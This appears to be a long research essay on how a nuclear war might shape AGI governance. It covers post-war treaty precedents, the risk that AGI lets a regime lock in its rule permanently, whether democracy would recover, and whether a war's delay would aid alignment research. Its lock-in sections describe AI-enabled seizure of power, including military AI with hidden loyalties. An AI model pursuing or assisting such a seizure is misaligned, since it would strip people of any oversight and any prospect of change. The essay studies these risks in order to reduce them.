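In an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik considers whether a catastrophe could unite enemies against a common threat. He cites the 1954 Robbers Cave experiment, in which two hostile groups of boys at a summer camp made peace after researchers gave them problems they had to solve together. Tomasik regards this hope as very speculative. Such unity seems least likely between countries that have just fought a nuclear war, because each would see the other as the threat. It is more plausible among countries that stayed out of the war and all faced the same famine.

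His example from history is the United Nations, which governments founded after the Second World War to prevent a third. But the allies did most of the planning during the war, and 50 countries signed the Charter in June 1945, six weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima. Japan joined only in 1956 and the two German states in 1973. Its founding is good evidence that the winners of a terrible war can agree with each other, but no evidence that enemies can, or that fear of a new weapon helps them do so.

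G. John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) explains why the winner of a war might accept rules. Ikenberry, a political scientist, compared the settlements after the wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945. A victor is strongest just after the war and expects its advantage to shrink, so it can gain by limiting its power in exchange for weaker states' lasting support for an order that suits it. He thought this worked best when the victor was far more powerful than other states and was a democracy, since outsiders can more easily see what a democracy is doing.

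A nuclear war might produce no such victor. The country in the best position to set rules could be one that had stayed out of the war, such as China after a war between Russia and NATO. China would have most of the remaining chips and could offer other countries access to them in exchange for accepting inspections. By Ikenberry's reasoning, those countries would be less willing to trust China than they were to trust the United States in 1945.

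The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is better evidence of whether enemies can agree. By the following June, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to set up a hotline between their capitals. In August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Talks on a test ban had been stuck for years because the Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil and the Soviets would allow no more than three. The negotiators avoided the problem by leaving out underground tests, the ones they couldn't reliably detect from abroad.

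That agreement depended on fear, but also on two intact governments and a rule that didn't require either side to trust the other to comply. It did little to slow the arms race. The Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States when it backed down over Cuba, but by about 1970 it had as many.

### When disaster did not bring agreement

The plan Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946 is the closest precedent for a treaty on AGI. An international authority would have owned or managed all dangerous atomic activity, starting with the uranium mines. The permanent members of the Security Council would have lost their veto over punishment for cheating. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union insisted that the United States give up its bombs first, and it refused to lose its veto. It was also building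 its own bomb, which inspectors would have found.

The circumstances for agreeing on control of atomic weapons were unusually good in 1946. The United States and the Soviet Union had been allies a year earlier, both had won the war, and everyone had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The two countries still argued about who must disarm first, and a similar argument seems likely if one country comes out of a nuclear war with most of the working AI chips.

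The League of Nations failed for different reasons. The US Senate refused to let the country join, although President Wilson had led the effort to create the League. The League also kept out Germany until 1926 and the Soviet Union until 1934, though both were among the states most likely to upset the peace settlement. When Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, the members condemned it but did little else, and Japan left.

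Tomasik thinks wars usually lead to more wars because each side remembers the other as the aggressor, and he doubts that the Second World War would have happened without the First. But one example doesn't prove the rule. France and Germany fought three wars in 70 years, yet in 1951 they joined four neighbours in placing their coal and steel industries under a common authority. This is an encouraging precedent for joint control of chip factories, because coal and steel were essential for making weapons. However, West Germany had lost the war and was still occupied, the United States protected both countries, and both feared the Soviet Union.

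Page Fortna's *Peace Time* (2004), a study of ceasefires between states after 1945, found that buffer zones and outside monitors made peace last longer, even between bitter enemies. Peace was less stable when neither side had won decisively. Practical arrangements can therefore help hostile states that survive a nuclear war, but a war that ended in exhaustion, with no clear winner, would make cooperation harder.

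### What the precedents have in common

| Agreement | Had the parties just fought each other? | Had the thing they wanted to control caused the disaster? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| League of Nations, 1920 | Mostly not | No | Did not prevent another world war |
| Geneva Protocol on poison gas, 1925 | Yes, with a clear loser | Gas had killed many soldiers | Little gas on European battlefields in the next war |
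| United Nations, 1945 | Mostly not | No | Still exists |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | No | The bomb had destroyed two cities | Never took effect |
| Coal and steel community, 1951 | Yes, with a clear loser | In part | Grew into the European Union |
| Hotline and test ban, 1963 | No | Nuclear missiles had caused the crisis | Both lasted |

The Korean War comes closer than any of these cases to a nuclear war without a winner, in which two hostile powers survive and neither can force terms on the other. The armistice of 1953 banned both sides from bringing in new kinds of weapons and assigned neutral inspectors to check. Each side accused the other of cheating, the inspections broke down in 1956, and the Americans renounced the ban in 1957. They moved nuclear weapons into South Korea the next year, but the ceasefire has mostly held.

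Even when a defeated state can't refuse inspections, they may not settle whether it is following the rules. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors in Iraq dismantled a secret nuclear programme that earlier inspections had missed. By 2003 Iraq had no significant stocks of banned weapons, but American leaders believed it did and invaded. Hidden AI models would be much harder to rule out than hidden missiles, since the weights of a large model fit on one hard drive.

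The agreements that lasted between nuclear rivals required little of either side. A hotline costs almost nothing, and the test ban didn't require laboratory inspections. The United States and Russia still use several such arrangements, including advance notice of missile launches. They also have round-the-clock centres for exchanging warnings, and on 11 September 2001 American officials used theirs to assure the Kremlin that the alert of US forces wasn't aimed at Russia. China has barely any such agreements with the United States, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations, so those two countries would have less to rebuild on after a war.

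Combatants could therefore plausibly restore an incident channel, or promise to keep AI out of decisions to launch. Perry World House already sees AI's role in nuclear forces as a promising subject for agreement, and argues that armies adopt new technology slowly enough for rules to keep up. Such a promise is hard to check, though, and the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) criticises nuclear states for not even having agreed what human control means. A cap on compute between recent enemies would be much harder, and looks unlikely for many years after a large exchange unless an outside power could enforce it. Countries that had stayed out of the war could more easily agree on a cap among themselves, but it would do little good if the combatants later rebuilt their programmes.

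### Whether survivors would learn a lesson about AI

Some people expect governments to take AI seriously only after a "warning shot", a disaster that frightens them but leaves them able to respond. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that fatal mistakes by military AI will keep happening "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He would rather governments worked out the dangers beforehand.

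Disasters sometimes lead states to agree on rules. In September 1986, five months after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station, dozens of countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed conventions on warning each other about nuclear accidents and helping with the response. But Chernobyl was a failure that hurt the country that owned the reactor. The bombing of Hiroshima showed that a weapon worked, and within two weeks Stalin had set up a special committee to build one. Survivors of a nuclear war might become more cautious about AI if it had malfunctioned and helped to start the war, but if it had helped one side to win or survive, that side's enemies would have good reason to want it too.

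The cause of the war might also be impossible to establish. The Arms Control Association describes how an officer under pressure could choose from a list of options drawn up by software, and trust the software more than his own judgement. If he chose badly and a war followed, investigators could blame the officer, the software or the enemy's behaviour. Many of the records and witnesses would be gone, and each government would prefer an explanation that blamed the other side.

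If AI had nothing to do with the war, survivors might put all their diplomatic effort into nuclear disarmament and see AI mainly as a way to grow food and restore electricity. Their disarmament work could still help them govern AI later. An inspectorate with the right to enter military sites, search for hidden factories and punish violations would have most of the legal powers that an AI agreement needs. If its members agreed, it could also inspect chip factories and data centres.

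A war over AI, like the one OscarD imagines, would leave little doubt that competing over AI was dangerous. Survivors who blamed the race between the two countries might want a treaty, but those who thought the war started because their own country had fallen behind might want to race harder.

Every agreement in the table came within seven years of the event that prompted it. After limited nuclear use, governments would be frightened while they could still build AGI or were close to being able to, so the shock seems most likely to produce AI rules in this case. After a large exchange, a cap on compute might not restrict anyone for ten or twenty years, and after a nuclear winter, the survivors' grandchildren might have to negotiate one. A recent shock isn't essential, since countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty 23 years after Hiroshima. But by then the United States and the Soviet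 Union had intact governments, nuclear arsenals, and a shared interest in stopping other countries from getting them.

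## Political values after the war and the risk of lock-in

The politics of a ruined country usually change as it recovers. Dictators die, voters tire of emergency laws, and children reject some of what their parents believed. But if AGI makes lock-in possible, a nuclear war that worsened politics for only a few decades could have permanent effects, provided someone built AGI during that time.

### How AGI could make a regime permanent

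Past dictatorships had rulers who died, and they depended on many people who could stop cooperating. Francisco Franco ruled Spain for 36 years, but the country held free elections less than two years after his death. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and at least 170,000 informers, together about one for every 60 people. The hardliners who tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991 failed within three days, partly because soldiers were unwilling to attack the parliament building.

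Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-In*, argue that AGI could remove such weaknesses. A computer can store many copies of a detailed statement of someone's goals and compare the copies to repair errors. AI systems could interpret that statement in new situations and carry it out, so the regime would never need a successor who might think differently. Finnveden and colleagues think such an institution could competently pursue a wide variety of goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

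AI would also greatly reduce the staff needed for surveillance. No police force has enough people to read everyone's letters and listen to everyone's calls, but AI systems could go through every message in a country and pick out people who might organise opposition. If robots and software also did the work of soldiers and officials, a ruler would no longer depend on their obedience.

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how advanced AI could help a small group seize power. Military AI might be loyal to one leader instead of to the state, or have loyalties that nobody could detect. A few people might also have sole access to AI that was better than any human at strategy, hacking or designing weapons. MacAskill thinks even a democracy could become autocratic if it alone had AGI, because citizens have less bargaining power once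 AI can replace their labour in the economy and the army.

The chip industry depends on companies in several countries, and MacAskill expects this to give those countries' governments some influence over whichever country leads in AI. That influence is one check on lock-in, but a nuclear war could destroy the companies or leave them dependent on a single surviving power.

People with good intentions could also lock in a bad arrangement. For instance, survivors might create a powerful world government to prevent a second nuclear war. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a hypothetical world government that removes a 1 per cent risk of terrorists killing everyone, but whose control over citizens makes all later civilisation 5 per cent less valuable. On those numbers, the government does more harm than good. Survivors could reduce the risk of lock-in by giving new institutions an expiry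 date. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, began with interim agreements and opened talks on permanent ones five years later.

### Doubts about lock-in

AI would not necessarily lock in anyone's values. Today's AI systems pick up their values in training, mixed in with everything else they know, and an AI that kept learning might drift away from its original values. A computer copy of a human brain would presumably change its mind as people do. Much of the early thinking about lock-in instead imagined an AI with an explicit goal that stayed the same however much the system learned. Owners could counter drift by restarting a system from a stored copy or using old copies to check new ones, but only if they wanted to keep the original values. Developers now retrain their models every few months and often change how they behave, so AI can make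 values easier to change as well as easier to preserve.

A ruler who controlled AGI might also have a change of heart, since with almost unlimited wealth and excellent advice, perhaps even a dictator would work out what is good and do it. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that the dictator might not care what is good, or might avoid moral questions in order to keep his existing preferences. That seems right, so nobody should count on a bad ruler improving with time. However, it doesn't show that a ruler could keep power against rivals who also had AGI.

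Some people who take lock-in seriously admit that the case for it is incomplete. Holden Karnofsky, who argues that AI could make this the most important century in history, calls his main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*. MacAskill writes in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* that he isn't very confident that events such as a global concentration of power or the creation of immortal beings will happen. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he still expects this century to settle about a third of the uncertainty (measured as variance) about how good the long-run future will be, though that figure is his own judgement. The technical argument shows that lock-in may be possible, but not that it is likely.

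### Whether democracies would survive

Nick Beckstead's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (GiveWell, 2015) sets out the case that a catastrophe could make politics worse. It starts from the claim that nobody knows why the last few centuries went so well. Democracy, religious tolerance, the abolition of slavery and women's equality all spread in that period, and he doubts that people agree on whether this was inevitable.

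Historians don't even agree on how inevitable technological development was. David Christian told Beckstead that some very general features of industrialisation, such as the use of fossil fuels, were essentially inevitable for a species that can pass on so much knowledge. Joel Mokyr thought nobody would ever have built digital computers without Europe's unusual scientific culture. Beckstead compares humanity to someone who is looking after a sapling, knows almost nothing about trees, and can't be sure it will grow normally after losing 40 per cent of its branches. He still guesses that full recovery is significantly more likely than not.

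Few past events are comparable. Each world war killed less than 5 per cent of humanity. The Black Death killed at least 30 per cent of Europeans, but it came before the rapid progress that Beckstead fears losing. Colin Rust, a commenter on his post, pointed out that the plague seems to have helped social progress in western Europe, where workers became scarce, wages rose and serfdom declined. In much of eastern Europe, however, landlords imposed harsher serfdom over the next few centuries. The plague left fields, tools and buildings intact, so each survivor had more to work with. A nuclear war would destroy those too, and its survivors might lack the bargaining power that workers gained in western Europe.

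Beckstead and MacAskill also argue more specifically that a war could destroy existing democracies. The United States and much of Europe would be major targets in a war with Russia.

OscarD thinks this gets the geography wrong. He expects China, Russia and much of Africa and the Middle East to suffer about as badly as the United States and Europe. The least affected places would probably be Australia, New Zealand, southern South America and possibly South Africa. They are a long way from likely targets, most have plenty of food, and their coasts provide fish and milder temperatures. Nearly all of them are democracies. His list comes partly from asking AI models, but he also cites a study that rated Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu as the most resilient island nations in a nuclear winter.

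The two sides are partly describing different wars. OscarD assumes a severe nuclear winter, in which distance and food supplies matter most. Beckstead and MacAskill's argument fits a large exchange between Russia and NATO that left China intact. Survival also isn't enough to give a democracy influence over AI. Australia, New Zealand, Argentina, Chile and Uruguay have about 100 million people between them and make no advanced chips. They might have decades to catch up after a severe nuclear winter, but probably wouldn't if China were intact.

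### Whether democracy would come back

MacAskill thinks the world is more democratic than we should expect it to be if history were rerun. If so, survivors who had to rebuild their politics from nothing would probably end up with less democracy than there is now. OscarD agrees this is probably true on average, but he still expects the civilisation that recovers to be democratic.

One of OscarD's reasons is that the number of democracies matters less than which communities reindustrialise first. He cites *Why Nations Fail* (2012), in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that inclusive institutions, which give many people political power and economic opportunity, support long-run growth. There is some evidence that such institutions also help after disasters. Societies with more political participation tended to recover better from catastrophes such as large volcanic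 eruptions, according to Existential Crunch's *Democratic Resilience*, part of a literature review on societal collapse.

This is a fairly good argument about who would be richest after several centuries, but a weaker one about who would build AGI first. The Soviet Union industrialised under Stalin, and South Korea and Taiwan did so mostly under authoritarian governments. China went from poverty to second place in AI without becoming a democracy. An autocracy might need only a few decades of fast growth to reach AGI, in which case a later slowdown wouldn't matter.

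The advantages of democracy could also depend on the rest of the world. If most of the surviving industrial powers were autocracies, they might refuse to trade with democracies or act together to weaken them. But modern democracy first emerged when nearly every state was a monarchy or an empire, so it can emerge even when most other states are undemocratic.

OscarD also expects that people in places like Australia and New Zealand would remember democracy and probably still want to restore it, even if reindustrialisation took tens or hundreds of years. Recent history supports this over shorter periods. Greece regained democracy after 7 years of military rule, Chile after 17, Spain 38 years after Franco's victory and Czechoslovakia 42 years after the communist takeover. However, these examples leave out countries that lost democracy and never regained it, and all four countries had rich democracies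 to trade with and imitate.

### Seventy-four civilisations

To find out how often democracy arises independently, OscarD had the AI model Claude list 74 major civilisations and score each for how democratic it was and how much an earlier democracy had influenced it. He quickly checked the borderline cases himself. Democracy appeared to have arisen independently about four times: in ancient Greece, in ancient India, among the Iroquois, and in Tlaxcala, a state in central Mexico that resisted the Aztecs. He concluded that if more than a few dozen independent states existed after a collapse, at least one would probably develop some democratic features.

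The arithmetic supports this conclusion if the scores are right. Four out of 74 is about 5.4 per cent. If each of 36 states independently had that chance of becoming democratic, the chance that at least one did so would be about 86 per cent. But four cases are too few to measure the rate well. The true rate could easily be anywhere from 2 to 13 per cent, which would put the chance of at least one democracy between about 50 and 99 per cent.

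OscarD calls this scoring exercise weak evidence because it is hard to judge how democratic past societies were and which of them developed democracy independently. Athens excluded women and slaves from politics, and a council of nobles governed Tlaxcala, so a stricter definition of democracy might leave no cases. A list of major civilisations also omits many small societies that made decisions together and left few records, which would make democracy look rarer than it was.

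Even a perfect count would be weak evidence about AI. If one state in 36 became democratic and democracy gave it no advantage, that state would have only a 1 in 36 chance of being the first to build AGI. These civilisations also lasted for centuries, so the count doesn't show how quickly democracy appears. Survivors of a nuclear war would know what elections and parliaments are, so Greece, Chile and Spain are more relevant cases than ancient Athens. OscarD himself suggests that democracy might have arisen around the time of industrialisation even without ancient examples.

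### Trust and open-mindedness

MacAskill expects global culture after a catastrophe to be less cooperative, less trusting, less impartial and less open-minded about morality. Beckstead fears that a culture opposed to the values of open societies could become established and spread, especially if world culture became more uniform.

OscarD expects values after the war to be about as good as before. He warns that people in every age tend to admire their own values, as Romans probably did, but he thinks the case for real moral progress is strong enough to overcome this doubt. Ruthless people might survive by looting soon after a war, but he thinks groups whose members help each other would probably do better over several years. He expects values to slip only part of the way back towards the historical average, because survivors would pass on beliefs such as the wrongness of slavery.

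Research on people who have lived through ordinary wars partly supports each view. The economist Michal Bauer and colleagues reviewed studies from several countries in *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (2016) and found that people who had seen more violence were later more likely to join community groups and more generous in experiments, but mostly towards members of their own group. A 2011 study of 33 nations by the psychologist Michele Gelfand and colleagues found that countries that had experienced more conflict, disasters and scarcity tended to have stricter social rules and less tolerance for people who broke them, though this is only a correlation.

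On this evidence, survivors would probably cooperate well with their neighbours but care less than before about outsiders and dissenters. These values might do little harm to everyday life in a recovering town, but they would be a poor basis for decisions about AGI, which would affect people in every country.

Distrust can also last longer than the event that caused it. Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon found in 2011 that Africans from the ethnic groups hit hardest by the slave trade still trusted other people less, more than a century after the trade ended. A country might therefore restore elections within a generation of a nuclear war but remain suspicious of foreigners for much longer.

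### If AGI arrives before politics recovers

David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after a nuclear winter, replied to OscarD's post that an eventual recovery of values may not be enough. In the meantime, he argued, the world might be more vulnerable to global totalitarianism, which could become permanent. Or values might be worse only temporarily, but for long enough to shape an AGI that then locked them in. Beckstead raised a similar worry in 2015, that an authoritarian regime could take root while science was stalled and later use advanced technology to stay in power for good.

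*Odds of recovering values after collapse?* splits recovery into two parts: the chance that technology recovers, and the chance that values have recovered too if it does. Denkenberger's reply suggests treating these as a race. Suppose that political institutions are worse after a war, and that each year there is a constant chance *r* that they recover and a constant chance *a* that somebody builds AGI. When one of the two finally happens, the chance that it is AGI depends only on the relative size of the two rates:

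chance that AGI comes first = *a* / (*a* + *r*)

If AGI takes 20 years on average, *a* is 0.05. If institutions take 50 years, *r* is 0.02, and the chance that AGI comes first is 0.05 / 0.07, or about 71 per cent.

| Average wait for AGI | Institutions take 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 67% | 83% | 91% | 95% |
| 20 years | 33% | 56% | 71% | 83% |
| 50 years | 17% | 33% | 50% | 67% |
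| 100 years | 9% | 20% | 33% | 50% |

A longer technological setback lowers the risk, as long as it doesn't also slow political recovery. With institutions that take 50 years, lengthening the average wait for AGI from 20 years to 100 cuts the chance that AGI comes first from 71 to 33 per cent. A complete pause has a similar effect. If nobody can build AGI for the first *D* years, institutions have that long to recover without competition, and the chance becomes:

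*e*^(−*rD*) × *a* / (*a* + *r*)

With the original rates, a 10-year pause lowers the chance to 58 per cent and a 30-year pause to 39 per cent.

If AGI would have been five years away without a war, adding the delays estimated earlier gives a wait of about 8 to 30 years after a large exchange and 20 to 105 years after a nuclear winter. If institutions take 50 years to recover in both cases, the chance that AGI comes first is roughly 63 to 86 per cent after the large exchange and 32 to 71 per cent after the nuclear winter. The less destructive war could therefore be more dangerous in this respect. This conclusion is fragile because a famine that killed billions would probably also do more lasting damage to institutions.

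In the comments on Beckstead's post, Sören Mindermann suggested that a setback might give people and institutions time to improve. Beckstead replied that a catastrophe could hold back social progress just as much as technology. In the model, if the war doubles both waiting times, from 20 and 50 years to 40 and 100, the chance that AGI comes first stays at 71 per cent. If institutions can't start to recover until people have enough food and electricity, the years of delay before then don't lower that chance either.

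The model leaves out the possibility that political and technological recovery help each other. If fast growth needs inclusive institutions, as OscarD suggests, the first country to build AGI would usually be one whose politics had already recovered, and the percentages in the table are too high. They could be too low if a frightened government put most of its surviving resources into AI.

The model also assumes that institutions get worse wherever AGI is likely to be built. If the chance of that is only 50 per cent, the 71 per cent falls to 36 per cent. The war would not account for all of that 36 per cent, because an autocracy might have built AGI first anyway. Even a bad government with AGI might be unable to make its rule permanent, or might not try.

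### A victor that rules for ever

In *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, Stephen Clare, writing as poppinfresh (2022), estimated the chance that the winner of a great-power war locks in its own values. He gives a 1 per cent chance that such a war, nuclear or not, is followed by a global totalitarian takeover, and a 1 per cent chance that such a takeover would be secure enough to count as an existential catastrophe. Together, these imply a 1 in 10,000 chance of that catastrophe if a great-power war happens.

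Clare's second figure is low mainly because his criterion is strict. The regime would have to eliminate all variation in values worldwide, and all hope of it in future. He mentions several technologies that might help a regime do this, including better surveillance, genetic engineering to make people docile, longer lives for leaders, and rule by AIs that don't die. He doesn't say how likely each one is. He warns that he is no expert, and that further research could change some of the model's estimates by a factor of ten.

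His 1 per cent for permanence looks too low if AGI is near. A totalitarian world government would need to stay in power until it had AGI, and then succeed in using AGI to secure its rule. The chance of the first step can be calculated with the formula from the last section, replacing the recovery of institutions with the collapse of the regime. If such a regime would last 50 years on average and AGI would take 20, there is a 71 per cent chance that AGI arrives before the regime collapses. For the second step, the table uses assumed chances of 10 and 50 per cent that the regime makes its rule permanent once it has AGI.

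| Chance of takeover after a war | Chance that it is permanent | Combined chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (Clare) | 1% (Clare) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 7% (71% × 10%) | 1 in 1,400 |
| 1% | 36% (71% × 50%) | 1 in 280 |
| 5% | 7% | 1 in 280 |
| 5% | 36% | 1 in 56 |

Only the first row comes from a published estimate, and the other inputs are illustrative. The result depends less on when AGI arrives than on what a regime could do with it. If AGI took 5 years instead of 20, the 71 per cent would rise only to 91. Raising the chance that AGI would make the regime permanent from 10 to 50 per cent would multiply the result by five, and there is hardly any evidence about what that chance is.

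A takeover could be more or less likely after a nuclear war than after the average war Clare had in mind. Two ruined powers with a few missiles left could probably stop each other from ruling the world, and both might be unable to occupy distant countries. A power that had stayed out of the war and then built AGI would face much weaker resistance. The 5 per cent in the table is meant for a case like that.

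A lock-in could also do great harm without meeting Clare's definition. For example, several states might each use AGI to make their own governments permanent. Some might be free and others brutal, and people in the brutal ones would have no prospect of change. This seems more likely than a single world regime because no state would have to conquer the others. No one appears to have estimated its probability.

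The estimate affects what people should do before a war. Clare points out that if the rise of fascism was inevitable, British and American rearmament in the 1930s was probably good for the long-run future, even if it made war more likely, because it made a Nazi victory less likely. He thinks a 1 in 10,000 danger of a bad winner is too small to affect such choices much. If the danger is 1 in 56, a government deciding whether to disarm to lower the risk of war would also have to consider who would win if war came anyway.

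## Whether a delay would make AI safer

Nobody yet knows how to make sure that an AI far more capable than people would do what people want, which is called the alignment problem. If this problem takes longer to solve than AGI takes to build, anything that delays AGI might prevent a catastrophe, and a nuclear war could delay it by decades.

The argument that a delay would make AI safer appeals most to people who are very pessimistic about AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that superintelligence would probably cause human extinction if companies built it soon, and that learning to build it safely might take decades of research. A nuclear war, by contrast, would probably leave survivors who could try again. It would also set back the largest AI projects, which need huge data centres, more than alignment research, some of which is theoretical or uses small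 models that would survive on hard drives. Safety research could therefore, in principle, catch up while the big projects stood still.

### State risks and step risks

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from remaining exposed to a danger, such as an asteroid strike or a nuclear war, so it grows with time. A step risk comes from a single transition, like the arrival of the first superintelligence. Waiting adds to state risks, but it can reduce a step risk if people use the time to prepare.

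*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) applies this distinction to the date of superintelligence. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower the risk by about one percentage point. For other dangers he used Toby Ord's estimates from *The Precipice*, which put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 1 in 1,000 per century each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. Including natural dangers, which add very little, these state risks total about 0.003 per cent a year, so a year's delay would remove roughly 300 times as much risk as it added. McAleese thought humanity could wait 1,000 years without accumulating much state risk.

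Other new technologies make waiting more dangerous. Ord's estimates of the risk from engineered pandemics and other man-made dangers, including unforeseen ones, add up to about 8 per cent this century, compared with 10 per cent for AI. A safe superintelligence might help people survive these dangers. McAleese concluded that an extra year's delay might still reduce the total risk, but that waiting for centuries probably wouldn't.

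A nuclear war would slow both AI and biotechnology, but it might slow biotechnology less because a biology laboratory needs far fewer specialised suppliers than an advanced chip factory. Survivors might therefore face engineered pandemics long before they had advanced AI to help them.

### What a 50-year delay costs

Suppose dangers other than AI have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe each year, which is roughly Ord's 8 per cent spread over a century. The chance of getting through 50 years is 0.999 to the power of 50, or 95.1 per cent, so a 50-year delay adds about 4.9 percentage points of risk. The delay lowers total existential risk only if it cuts AI risk by more than about that much.

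The exact figure depends on how dangerous AI was to begin with. Let *S* be the chance of surviving the delay, *p* the AI risk without a delay and *q* the AI risk after it. The delay reduces the total risk if:

*S* × (1 − *q*) > 1 − *p*

If *p* is 10 per cent, the delay must cut AI risk by at least 4.6 percentage points. If *p* is 50 per cent, a cut of 2.6 points is enough, because AI would have caused a catastrophe anyway in half of the cases where another danger struck first. If research cuts the risk by one point a year, as McAleese guesses, 50 years of it would cut the risk by far more than either figure.

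But 0.1 per cent is a peacetime figure, and the other dangers could be greater after a nuclear war. Survivors might rearm and fight again, and they would have fewer hospitals and laboratories to deal with an epidemic. *Artificial intelligence as exit strategy from the age of acute existential risk* describes nuclear war as a funnel for lesser risks, since financial, ecological and political crises all make war more likely, and a poor and hungry world would have plenty of them. If the yearly risk were 0.3 per cent, a 50-year delay would add a 14 per cent risk, and an AI risk that started at 50 per cent would have to fall by about 8 percentage points to make up for it.

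The calculation can also overstate the risk added by a delay, because it assumes that safe AI would end every other danger at once. If safe AI only halved those dangers, the delay would add about 2.5 per cent instead of 4.9.

### What the time would be used for

McAleese's estimate of one point a year assumes that alignment researchers keep working. He expected their progress to depend on how many researchers there were, how hard the remaining problems were, and how closely the systems they studied resembled the first superintelligence. A war would reduce their numbers and make it harder to study the most advanced systems. Many of the best-known safety groups are in or near San Francisco and London, and much of their money comes from AI companies or donors who made fortunes in technology. The leading models run in data centres that a war would destroy or leave without power.

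Some work could continue in countries that stayed out of the war. A small team with a few hundred chips could still study open-weight models, if someone fed and paid them. But governments dealing with a famine would probably want their computer scientists to work on something else.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives another reason to expect safety research to progress slowly before AGI. Until AGI exists, he argues, researchers can study only weaker systems and develop methods they hope will still work later. Once they have the real system, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He expects this to produce a "safety windfall", with very fast progress for weeks or months and fairly fast progress for about another year. After that, progress would slow and eventually almost stop. These phases are assumptions, but if he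 is right, a war that came years before AGI would mostly prolong the period in which safety research is less productive.

The argument for a delay is strongest if the war comes just after someone builds AGI but before it is widely used. If a copy of the model survived, along with enough chips and researchers to study it, the researchers could gain much of Bostrom's windfall while the rest of the industry was in ruins. However, the copy might belong to a government that wanted to use it in the war.

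In a more typical case, if a war delayed AI by 20 years and alignment research went at a tenth of McAleese's rate, AI risk would fall by 2 points, from 50 to 48 per cent. Other dangers, at 0.1 per cent a year, would offset about 1 of those points. Post-war racing would then cancel the remaining benefit if it raised AI risk by 1 point. With research at the full rate, racing would have to raise AI risk by about 19 points to do so. An event big enough to delay AI for decades would also change who builds it and how, and those changes could easily matter more than the extra time.

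Poverty could reduce spending on safety too. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that people become more willing to pay for safety as they get richer, so faster growth can lower the total risk even when some new technologies are dangerous. A war would make people poorer, and survivors might cut precautions they would once have thought worth the cost.

In an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik considered whether a catastrophe would give people more time to reflect on the risks of technology, and found it very unclear whether the overall effect would be good or bad. Technological progress can also bring wisdom, better ways to monitor dangerous projects, and enough prosperity for more people to think about such questions. People who are frightened or struggling to survive have less energy for them. The extra years might not be peaceful, since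 *How will a nuclear war end* points out that the combatants could keep fighting through a nuclear winter.

### How much risk survivors would accept

Even if safety research continued, survivors might not wait for it to finish. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, imagines people who face a constant yearly danger *d* until they deploy a superintelligence that would protect them. Meanwhile, safety research reduces the risk from the AI itself by a proportion *r* each year. Waiting stops being worthwhile once the AI risk has fallen to:

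*d* / (*d* + *r*)

In Binder's example, *d* is 0.1 per cent and *r* is 10 per cent, so people should wait until the AI risk is about 1 per cent. But he observes that most decision-makers care more about their own survival than about humanity's. A government that fears a nuclear attack faces a higher *d* than humanity as a whole, so it will accept more AI risk than is good for everyone else. The table applies the formula to larger dangers and slower research.

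| Yearly danger to the decision-maker | AI risk it accepts if research cuts the risk by 10% a year | AI risk it accepts if research cuts the risk by 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 1% | 9% | 33% |
| 5% | 33% | 71% |

A nuclear war would probably move survivors down the table and to the right, because they would fear another attack and make slower progress on safety. The 71 per cent figure is an extreme case that assumes a working AI would remove the danger completely. Still, a war that gave people more time to work on safety could also make them less willing to use that time.

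### A chosen pause and a forced one

Governments or companies could also delay AI deliberately. Barnett and Scher want states to build an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical controls needed to stop dangerous AI work everywhere. States would then halt the most advanced projects until researchers had good reason to think it was safe to continue.

| | Chosen pause | Pause forced by a nuclear war |
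|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | Keep working, with the latest models | Many die or have more urgent work |
| Timing | Can wait until it would help most | Comes whenever the war does |
| End | When tests look good enough, or when an agreement fails | When electricity and chips return |
| Relations between states | Depends on how they agreed to it | Probably hostile |

A deliberate pause can also go wrong. Bostrom warns that people might pause too early and refuse to pause again when it mattered, or that work might move to secret military projects. Enforcing a worldwide ban could require a control system that later turned totalitarian. He thinks the best kind of pause is one in which the leading developer uses part of its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends on its own when a competitor catches up. After a nuclear war, a developer could do this only if its laboratory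 and its lead had both survived.

Bostrom generally favours short pauses, partly because he counts only the interests of people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most diseases and reverse ageing. His simplest formula gives a best wait of about nine years if AI risk starts at 50 per cent and research cuts it by a tenth each year. The best wait would fall to about four years if the ordinary death rate doubled, as it might if food were scarce after a war. The statistician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, regards Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Counting future generations would favour longer waits, because extinction would prevent them from ever living. But frightened and hungry survivors might well share Bostrom's focus on the living and put themselves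 first.

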